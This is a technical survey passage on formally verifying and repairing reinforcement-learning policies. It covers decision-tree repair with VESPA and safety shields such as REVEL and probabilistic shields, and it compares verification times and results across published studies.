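The case for trees as verifiable policies rests partly on the difficulty of verifying neural networks, which has become easier since Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues report on a 2026 competition that still includes the aircraft collision-avoidance networks used to test early verifiers. The original checks on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each check. Its largest network had 138 million parameters, but the properties checked for that network concerned small changes to an image, not the behaviour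 of a controller.

The winner in both 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN, first calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. In a separate test on 60,000 image-classification properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, it ran out of time on 5 per cent overall and 14 per cent for the hardest network. These networks were specially trained to be robust, so ordinary networks could be harder to verify.

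Stability proofs are no longer an advantage of trees either. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify the stability of a neural policy except by checking the state space piece by piece. In a run of more than ten minutes, that method covered a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume they had proved stable for the tree. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes one set of problems on the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor and another on proving that systems with two to six state variables can never leave a safe region.

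Most of that competition examines networks on their own. Safety over many steps also depends on the environment, and progress on verifying a neural controller together with the system it controls has been slower. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to do this with four tools, on controllers with at most about a thousand neurons. The tools solved almost the same problems as in 2025, though one became several times faster on some of them.

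The quadrotor results show that the large gap in verification time between neural controllers and trees in 2019 is a poor guide to today's tools. In 2019, verifying a neural controller for the quadrotor that Schilling and colleagues later used meant dividing the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. Their 177-node tree took between 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes for the whole set, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. In 2026, a tool called CORA verified a neural controller for a more detailed quadrotor, with 12 state variables instead of six, in 33 seconds. Another tool needed 58 minutes for the same problem, and a third could not solve it. The models, starting states and computers differ, so these times don't show that networks are now easier to verify than trees.

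Neural controllers for cart-pole remain difficult to verify. Only CORA verified the competition's version, and only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40 per cent, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume. The property was much stricter than the one for the five-node tree, because the controller had to bring both the pole and the cart almost to rest within 8 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the high frequency of control steps, which lets over-approximation build up more often. Over-approximation also affects trees whenever a set straddles a threshold.

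Training can also make a network easier to verify. On a task where a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with ordinary training. It took 2.3 seconds for a network of the same size that had been trained on sets of states instead of single states. For someone who needs a proof but doesn't need to read the policy, a network trained this way is an alternative to a tree.

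## Retraining a tree on the failures a verifier finds

Bastani and colleagues repaired their toy Pong tree by hand after studying one counterexample, and left automatic repair to future work. König and colleagues' method, VESPA (Verifiable Symbolic Policy Adaptation), repairs a tree by retraining it. It uses a verifier to find where the tree fails, trains the tree from situations shortly before those failures, and uses the verifier again to check the result.

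### High-scoring trees that fail verification

König and colleagues first ran a verifier on six cart-pole trees, each with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. Three were made with VIPER and three with SYMPOL, the direct training method of Marton and colleagues. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps, the length of the 2018 proof, but could not prove any of them safe for 200.

Since an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, König and colleagues also simulated the VIPER trees from 100 million random starting states. Two of the three high-scoring ones really did fail before step 200. One of these failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. The chance that a test of 1,000 episodes includes at least one such failure is

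$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{12}{10^8}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.00012,$$

or about 1 in 8,300. A tester would need about 25 million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Even if each failure lost all 500 steps, together they would lower the average return by only 0.00006. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) argue in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* that trained policies still contain failures partly because rare ones barely reduce the expected reward, so training does little to remove them.

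Neural policies show a similar gap. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained lane-following policies with five existing methods. All five were safe from more than 99.9 per cent of sampled starting points, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe from every starting point for more than eight steps.

### How VESPA retrains a tree

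VESPA starts from a trained tree and repeats these steps:

1. Verify the tree by moving boxes of possible states forward one step at a time, and record the actions that led to each box.
2. At the first step where a box leaves the safe set, take the part of the box that lies outside.
3. Trace that part back in time by undoing its recorded actions.
4. Retrain the tree with PPO for 100,000 steps. Start about half of the episodes in the traced regions and the rest in the usual starting states, so that the tree doesn't forget how to handle those.
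5. Verify the new tree and decide whether it replaces the current one. If it doesn't, discard it and retrain the current tree with a different random seed.

The one-dimensional system from the previous section shows how tracing back works. The policy adds 0.3 to x if x is below 0 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise, and x starts between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose x must stay between −0.35 and 0.28. After one step, the negative starting states have moved to [0.2, 0.3), and those above 0.28 exceed the upper limit. Subtracting the 0.3 that the policy added shows that they started between −0.02 and 0. If retraining from those starting states moves the tree's threshold from 0 to −0.02, the policy subtracts 0.2 from them instead, and the system stays within the limits forever.

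On cart-pole, VESPA traces each failure back ten steps. If the first violation is at step 65, the new episodes start at step 55 and last for the remaining 145 steps. Starting at the violation would be useless because the pole has already fallen. Starting ten steps earlier may also be too late for some states, and VESPA doesn't check whether any sequence of pushes could still save the pole. König and colleagues chose ten steps after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 on separate trees.

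For mountain car, the property is instead that the car must reach the top within 200 steps from every starting position. König and colleagues call a policy that does this safe, although missing the goal causes no harm. A miss can be detected only at the end but may result from the first push, so VESPA traces it back all 200 steps. The verifier divides the range of starting positions into 16,384 intervals and checks each separately.

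On cart-pole, a new tree replaces the current one if the verifier proves it safe for at least as many steps. On mountain car, the new tree must either pass from every starting position or pass on a strictly larger share of the intervals than the current one. The loop ends when a tree passes completely, or after 11 rounds on cart-pole and five on mountain car. A cart-pole run also ends if the verifier runs out of memory on a new tree after getting further than it did with the current one.

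### What the counterexamples add

König and colleagues measured the effect of the counterexamples by running the same loop without them. This control used the same verifier and acceptance rules, but started every episode in the usual starting states. They ran each version 48 times on cart-pole and 60 times on mountain car.

| Result (averages are means over runs) | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
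|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Cart-pole: runs that ended out of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mountain car: intervals proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain car: runs fully proved | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, the control achieved about three-quarters of VESPA's gain in verified steps. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from further training combined with a verifier that rejects worse trees. The counterexamples mainly sped up the improvement. VESPA averaged at least 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, a level the control needed ten rounds to reach. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 matched pairs of runs and behind in five.

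The final difference on cart-pole is uncertain because many runs ran out of memory. For those runs, the number of verified steps is only a lower bound, and no run produced a proof for all 200 steps. The results also leave out 13 trained trees for which the verifier ran out of memory before it found any violation, so they cover only trees whose first apparent failure came early enough for the verifier to find.

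On mountain car, both versions succeeded in 42 of the 60 pairs, VESPA alone in 11 and the control alone in four. If the counterexamples made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the pairs are independent, but all 60 started from just six policies, so the evidence that the counterexamples helped is even weaker. The proofs are a clear advance because they cover every starting position, whereas earlier proofs for this task covered only 15 to 30 per cent of the range.

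König and colleagues didn't test a source of difficult starting states that takes less computation, such as failures found by simulation. Simulation might work just as well for a tree that fails often. But for the tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts, simulation would need over 8 million episodes on average to find one failure, so a verifier could be worth the extra computation.

### Longer proofs and lower returns

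VESPA's cart-pole trees lost 73 points of return on average, compared with 19 for the control. König and colleagues suggest that this is because training episodes stopped at step 200 while the return counts 500 steps, but the control had the same limit, so it can't fully explain the difference. VESPA's practice episodes were often even shorter, and half of them began in unusual states, which may have made the trees worse at ordinary balancing. The median return was 492, so a minority of trees must account for most of the loss.

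The retrained trees were therefore proved safe for more steps but failed more often over a full episode. The acceptance rule allows this because it ignores the return. In an extreme case, a tree that is safe for 65 steps and always fails at step 66 could replace one that is proved safe for 64 steps and almost never fails.

The number of verified steps also depends on how precise the verifier is. König and colleagues tested this by splitting the starting states that led to a tree's first reported violation into 16 parts and verifying each part separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every part passed the step where the verifier had reported the violation, so those reports were false alarms, although real failures may occur at later steps. König and colleagues argue that false alarms don't harm retraining, since the counterexamples improved the results. But some of the improvement on cart-pole may come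 from the trees becoming easier to verify without becoming safer.

The mountain-car results are more reliable in this respect. In a separate check, 98.6 per cent of the intervals without a proof contained a starting position from which the car actually missed the goal.

### Accepting a tree by proof or by estimate

Ringer and Tokic accept a pruned tree if its measured return stays high enough. This test would almost certainly accept the tree with 12 failures in 100 million, but it would reject many of the trees whose return collapsed during retraining. A cautious user could require both a proof and a minimum return. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) do this for neural networks in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*. Their repair ends only when the network is verified safe and its performance is above a threshold.

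Another option is to test safety statistically. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) accepts a cart-pole policy if, with 99 per cent confidence, it breaks the safety rules in at most 1 per cent of cases. A tester who draws starting states at random can reach that conclusion after 459 episodes without a failure. The tree with 12 failures in 100 million would easily pass, since its failure rate is about 83,000 times lower than the limit.

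König and colleagues consider any probabilistic guarantee insufficient for safety-critical uses. Their argument is strongest when the starting states aren't random, because a system that keeps returning to one of the 12 bad starts would fail every time. But the proof covers only the idealised cart. On a physical cart, friction or a slightly heavier pole could easily cause more failures than 12 in 100 million. A statistical test on the real cart would include these effects.

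### Known dynamics and the cost of more variables

VESPA needs a model that gives exactly one next state for each state and action, and it uses the model's inverse to trace failures back. It therefore doesn't cover the earlier slippery maze, where one move in ten goes astray. In *Counterexample-Guided Policy Improvement for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) propose a similar loop for decision trees in known models with random transitions, but they report no experiments with it.

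The computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. In mountain car, the car always starts at rest, so the verifier only has to divide the range of starting positions. Dividing all four cart-pole variables as finely would produce about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes. König and colleagues therefore start cart-pole from a single box, which the tree's thresholds then split into pieces. The verifier drops a piece only if another piece with the same action contains it. Merging neighbouring pieces into larger boxes would save memory but cause more false alarms.

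Neural policies face the same problem. Wu and colleagues could train policies with proofs covering 80 steps for a system with three state variables, 50 steps for systems with four or six, and 15 steps for a drone with twelve.

### Repairing neural policies

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta repair neural policies using failures found by search instead of proof. They train a second policy from the states just before each failure, then adjust the original policy towards it. This needs only a simulator, but it doesn't prove that the repaired policy is safe.

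Wu and colleagues add a penalty to training whenever the verifier's boxes touch the unsafe region, and they lengthen the horizon one step at a time. If some starting states still fail, they train a separate policy for those. The verifier proved their lane-following policy safe for 80 steps, but the policy's average reward was 214, compared with at least 326 for the ordinary methods. In the other four tasks, the reward was similar to or better than that of the existing methods.

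Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, point out that a repair loop with a complete verifier returns a safe policy if it ends, but it isn't guaranteed to end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that repair does end for some simple models, such as linear classifiers, but can run forever for neural networks when the safety property covers an unbounded set of inputs. VESPA avoids this by limiting the number of rounds, so it can stop without proving that the policy is safe.

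Retraining can also create new failures, because it may change the policy anywhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid this with ReachECO, which changes only the actions that need changing. It works on neural controllers that divide the state space into small boxes with one action each, like the leaves of a tree. When the verifier finds a violation, ReachECO looks for a different action that keeps the system safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again. This backtracking deals with the states where VESPA's practice may start too late. A solver then chooses one action for each box so that all the repairs work together.

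ReachECO repaired all five controllers for a car following another vehicle, with proofs that cover unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. On another driving task, a controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but did not pass verification. It passed after ReachECO changed its action in 39 boxes, although Kresse and colleagues note that some of those changes may have been responses to false alarms.

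The same approach could make a decision tree much harder to read. In cart-pole, separating one small box from the rest of a leaf takes up to eight tests, two for each variable. Thirty-nine such repairs could add 312 tests, while VESPA's trees have at most 127. VESPA keeps the tree within its original size limit, but retraining can change any of its tests and actions, so a person who has read the old tree has to read all of the new one.

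## Staying safe while the policy is still learning

VESPA starts many of its practice episodes shortly before an apparent failure. On a physical cart, the pole would fall repeatedly until the retrained tree passed verification, and the proof would cover only the tree's behavior from then on.

Agents trained with other methods, such as Conservative Q-Improvement with its random actions, also make mistakes before anyone checks the result. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava in a small grid world. The agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

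Safety during learning can mean keeping the agent out of forbidden states, or keeping its return from falling far below the baseline's.

### A limit on lost return

Conservative exploration is the usual name for keeping up the return during learning. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, require the following after every episode k:

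$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} J(\pi_l) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_b)$$

Here J is a policy's expected return, π_l is the policy the agent used in episode l, π_b is the baseline, and α is the share of the baseline's return the user is willing to lose. "Conservative" here means that the agent's total return never falls far below the baseline's.

Suppose the baseline returns 100 per episode and α is 10 per cent. In the first episode, the agent may try only a policy with an expected return of at least 90. If it uses the baseline for nine episodes, it collects 900, which is all that the condition requires after ten, so the tenth policy can return nothing. Because the condition allows a disastrous episode after enough baseline episodes, it cannot replace a safety property.

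The agent doesn't know the true returns of the policies it tries. Daoudi and colleagues' algorithm estimates them by weighting the episodes recorded so far, as in off-policy evaluation, and subtracts a margin for error. If the total of these cautious estimates would not meet the condition, the agent uses the baseline for that episode. Daoudi and colleagues prove that the condition holds after every episode with high probability, and that the number of episodes that use the baseline grows far more slowly than the total number of episodes.

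The proof requires policies to overlap enough that episodes from one are informative about another. Trees with a single action per leaf have little overlap, which is also why records from a deployed tree were so uninformative. In one version of the algorithm, the agent draws the policy's parameters at random before each episode, which might suit a tree's thresholds. Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't scale to high-dimensional problems. They also outline a looser scheme that works with any learning method and any off-policy estimate.

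### What a shield does

A shield keeps the agent out of forbidden states by controlling which of its actions take effect. Pranger and Könighofer distinguish two designs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the training algorithm must handle a restricted list. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces unsafe choices, so it works with any training algorithm. However, replacing an action can distort learning, because the reward then comes from an action the agent didn't choose.

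One way to build a post-shield is to use a policy that a verifier has proved safe, together with its inductive invariant. If the agent's proposed action is certain to lead to a state inside the invariant, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the verified policy chooses the action.

The one-dimensional policy that adds 0.3 to x when x is below 0 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise has the invariant [−0.2, 0.3). Suppose x is 0.1 and the learning agent proposes to add 0.15. The shield allows this because the result, 0.25, is inside the invariant. If the agent proposes to add 0.25, the result would be 0.35, which is outside, so the shield subtracts 0.2 instead and x becomes −0.1. x stays inside the invariant at every step of training, whatever the agent proposes.

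The same policy also has larger invariants, such as the set of all values strictly between −0.35 and 0.35. With that invariant, the shield would also allow the agent to add 0.22 at x = 0.1. A shield built on a small invariant therefore blocks some harmless actions.

A small verified tree could serve as the checked policy. In their proof for the five-node cart-pole tree, Schilling and colleagues compute a set of states that the system never leaves under the tree's control. A learning agent could choose any push that was sure to keep the system in that set. If its chosen push might not, the tree would choose that one push instead.

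### How REVEL updates its shield

A fixed shield can hold an agent back for the whole of training if its designer chose a cautious policy with a small invariant. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present REVEL, which replaces the shield several times as the agent learns. At any moment the agent follows this combined policy:

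$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here f is a neural network, g is the checked policy, and φ is its invariant. P^# is a worst-case model that gives every state that could follow an action. The network's action takes effect only if all of those states lie in φ.

The checked policy is piecewise linear. An ordered list of conditions divides the state space into regions, and each region has a linear formula for the action. This resembles Bastani and colleagues' stable cart-pole tree, whose leaves also hold formulas, except that a single condition in the checked policy can combine several variables.

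REVEL works as follows:

1. Start with a checked policy g and its invariant φ, both supplied by a person.
2. Train a neural network to imitate g, for example with DAgger.
3. Improve the network with policy-gradient updates while g and φ stay fixed.
4. Fit a new piecewise-linear policy to the behaviour of the combined policy, accepting only policies that the verifier can prove safe, and compute the new invariant.
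5. Return to step 2 with the new g and φ.

The network can change in any way during step 3 without affecting safety, because safety depends only on g, φ and the test between them, so REVEL never has to verify the network. The best tools available to Anderson and colleagues couldn't verify a single network from their tasks within half an hour.

Step 4 is the difficult one. REVEL picks a region, splits it in two with a flat boundary and fits a separate formula to each half. Before each small adjustment to a formula's numbers, the verifier finds a range around the current numbers in which every formula is safe, and the adjustment must stay within it. The verifier therefore checks only formulas near the path of the search, which is much easier than finding all the safe ones in advance. REVEL keeps the new division if it brings the shield closer to the combined policy.

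REVEL extends PROPEL, a 2019 method that also alternates between improving a flexible policy and fitting a compact symbolic one to it, but has no safety check.

The network learns nothing from the steps in which the shield acts, because its own proposal had no effect. It may therefore keep proposing dangerous actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place. For the same reason, Anderson and colleagues' bound on the return lost in learning grows with the share of steps the shield takes over, and further rounds of training don't remove this part of the loss. The bound also assumes a convex cost, which neural policies rarely have.

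### Results on ten tasks

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two neural methods that have no worst-case guarantee. They trained the first, DDPG, an ordinary training method, with a reward penalty for each violation. The second, constrained policy optimization (CPO), tries to keep violations below a limit. The table gives the average number of violations per training run, over five runs, and the share of REVEL's computing time spent building shields.

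| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL time spent on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
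| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

The pendulum runs lasted 100,000 steps, so CPO averaged about one violation every ten steps. Violations vary in seriousness, from swinging too fast on the pendulum to breaking a speed limit on the road tasks and hitting the car in front in cruise control. The paper gives no count for REVEL and relies on its proof instead.

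REVEL gave up little performance to stay safe. It roughly matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks and beat CPO on four. To test whether updating the shield helps, Anderson and colleagues also ran REVEL with its starting shield fixed. Updating the shield improved performance on four tasks, by a wide margin on mountain car and the one-dimensional noisy road. In the task with an obstacle on the route, the agent with the fixed shield turned sharply where the shield intervened, while REVEL's path was smooth. In cruise control, the agent with the fixed shield braked earliest, and REVEL got closer to the lead car before slowing down.

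The drawback of shields is the computing time needed to build them, which was most of the total on eight tasks, averaging 87 per cent. On the two-dimensional noisy road, REVEL spent about seven hours building five shields and 16 minutes training the network. Pendulum and cruise control were much faster because their safety properties are simple.

### What REVEL needs and what it returns

The guarantee holds only if the worst-case model includes everything the real system can do. Anderson and colleagues built this model by hand for each task, starting from the physics and replacing curved functions, such as sines, with straight-line upper and lower bounds. If a road is more slippery than the model allows, an action that passed the test can still take the car out of the invariant. They warn that users who describe the environment or the safety property badly may trust a system that isn't safe.

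REVEL also needs a policy that is proven safe before learning begins. It can improve a mediocre controller, as long as that controller is safe. The proofs in the experiments show only that no violation can occur within a fixed number of steps (the verification horizon) from any state in φ. This is weaker than a true inductive invariant, which guarantees safety for any number of steps.

The policy that REVEL returns combines a neural network with a symbolic shield. People can read the shield to learn which states the system should stay in and what it does when the shield takes over. The rest of the time the network chooses the actions, and its choices remain opaque. Unlike a small tree, which offers both safety and readability, REVEL can make the agent safe without making its policy readable, as long as a program can check the shield. Readability would still help people predict what the agent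 does within the safe set, or notice that the designer's safety property left something out.

### Reading a shield

Shields are often unreadable, because many are lookup tables that list the allowed actions for every state without explanations. One such table, for a simulated car on a three-lane highway, has 232,216 entries. Turning the table into a decision tree helps less than it would for an ordinary policy, because a shield allows every action that is safe enough, not just one. With five actions, there are 31 possible combinations of allowed actions, and the tree has to separate states that have different combinations.

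*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) divides the explanation among three kinds of tree. A Level 1 tree sorts states by risk. In a safe state every action is acceptable, and in a critical state only some are. In a dangerous state every action is too risky, so the shield allows only the least risky, and in an unsafe state the violation has already happened. Each critical or dangerous leaf has its own Level 2 tree, which gives the allowed actions. A Level 3 tree shows what could happen if the agent took a blocked action and then acted as safely as possible.

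In one example, a vehicle at position 3 approaches an object at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The Level 1 tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The Level 2 tree allows only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. The Level 3 tree shows that at its present speed the vehicle would be at position 5 after one step, and that even if it braked from there, it would collide within two more steps.

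The table compares the sizes of the trees, in nodes, with the size of the original lookup table. The Level 2 figures are averages.

| Task | Entries in lookup table | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
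| Taxiing aircraft, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

(For three lanes with variable speed, the paper's appendix gives slightly under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2.)

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. With fixed speeds, the single tree is no bigger than the Level 1 and Level 2 trees together. The hierarchy helps most with three lanes and variable speed, where explaining one decision takes two trees with about 100 nodes in total instead of one with 555. It helps less with checking the whole shield. The Level 1 tree in that setting has 29 leaves, and if 12 or more of them need a Level 2 tree of average size, the hierarchy is larger than the single tree. With two lanes and variable speed, the average Level 2 size also hides one difficult tree with 81 nodes, because the others are small.

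The trees are small in large part because people defined quantities for them, such as the distance that would remain if the car braked now. Rieder and colleagues note that adding a quantity for some special cases would drastically shrink the largest Level 1 tree, but defining it would require more knowledge of the task.

Unlike the explanations that Rudin criticises, the Level 1 trees match the shield in every state. They explain which actions the agent may take, but the agent is still a neural network that chooses among them. Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees but left a user study to future work, so it isn't known how well operators understand the trees.

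Exact trees can't correct a wrong model either. In the three-lane task with variable speed, the shield allowed no risk, yet the agent crashed a few times in training because the model didn't quite match the simulator. An operator who asked about one of those actions would have received a clear but wrong assurance that it was safe.

### When some risk is acceptable

On slippery ground, an agent may have no action that is certain to be safe, so a shield that accepts no risk would block almost every action. Probabilistic shields therefore allow actions with a small risk. Rieder and colleagues set the limit at 7.5 per cent on one frozen-lake map. The shield blocks a move north from one cell because it carries an 8 per cent chance of ending in a hole, even if the agent takes the safest moves afterwards.

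Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose that at every step an agent can take either a shortcut with a 1 per cent risk of a crash or a slower route with no risk. A shield with a limit of 1 per cent allows every shortcut, and an agent that takes 20 of them has about an 18 per cent chance of crashing.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, bound the total risk instead, and prove that a shield can't always keep every policy within the limit without interfering with some that already meet it. Suppose a robot is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and one that certainly causes a crash, and the total risk may be at most 50 per cent. A policy that would crash in only one room, left or right, meets the limit, but one that would crash in both doesn't. When the robot is in the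 left room and the policy chooses the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable policy. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, the total risk can reach 100 per cent. When the permitted risk is zero, a shield can enforce the limit without interfering with any acceptable policy.

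Heck and colleagues restrict the agent's choices to keep risk within the limit. Their online shield initially allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices it blocked and allows one if even the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would permit stays within the limit. The order matters because a choice allowed early can use up the risk that a more useful one would have needed. They also show that the shield has to wait until the episode ends, because updating it after every step could let unsafe policies through, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

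In a power-management task with a failure limit of 1 per cent, an agent that ignored safety failed 47.9 per cent of the time. An older kind of shield, which limits the added risk of each action, made no difference. The online shield cut failures to about 1 per cent and allowed 79 per cent of the agent's choices, compared with 77 per cent for a shield that accepts no added risk. In a slippery corridor with a failure limit of 10 per cent, the online shield allowed 20 per cent of a similar agent's choices, ten times as many as the shield that accepts no added risk.

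These shields keep the probability of entering a forbidden state in each episode at or below a chosen limit, rather than guaranteeing that the agent never enters one. The difference is large over the many episodes of training. With a limit of 1 per cent, 1,000 episodes can include ten failures on average without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows every transition probability exactly.

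These shields are also harder to read. The actions they allow can depend on everything the agent has done in the episode, so a tree that tests only the current state can't represent them. Heck and colleagues also built shields that ignore the past, but in many cases these allowed considerably fewer actions.

### Learning the probabilities during training

Designers often know what could happen after an action but not how likely each outcome is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts from a map of the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities as the agent learns. The method counts the outcomes of each action, turns the counts into a range for each probability, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. By default it assumes the worst probabilities within those ranges. The shield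 allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95 per cent probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within 1 percentage point of the safest.

The method offers little protection at first. Before the first update, the ranges are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe, and the shield mostly falls back on whichever action seems least bad. The shield also can't distinguish a known dangerous action from one the agent has hardly tried. If the agent always obeyed the shield, it might never collect the data to show that a blocked action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of steps and choose any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

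In most of the environments, training with the learned shield produced about as many violations as training with a shield computed from the true probabilities, and generally fewer than training with no shield. In the final policies, the probability of an unsafe episode ranged from zero to 8.3 per cent. The highest figure came from a task in which an aircraft must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. That figure exceeds the shield's 5 per cent limit, but the limit applies to each decision and not to the whole episode, and the shield was mostly using its fallback rule. Brorholt and colleagues add that the agent settled early on a mediocre route. It had more data about that route than about any other, so the route looked safer and the shield kept the agent on it.

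Only one of the methods tested for estimating the ranges has a statistical guarantee. It sets the ranges to contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, which was 90 per cent in the experiments. With the standard inequality it uses, estimating a single probability to within 1 percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,000 trials of the same action in the same state. Sometimes the method never had enough data to produce a useful shield. The default method needs less data but has no such guarantee. Even when there is a guarantee, it applies only to the shield's model of the environment, and the shield does not control the 5 per cent of steps that are random.

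How far the shield looks ahead can matter as much as the data. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it might slip, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes under the final policy were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe under the final policy when the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead.
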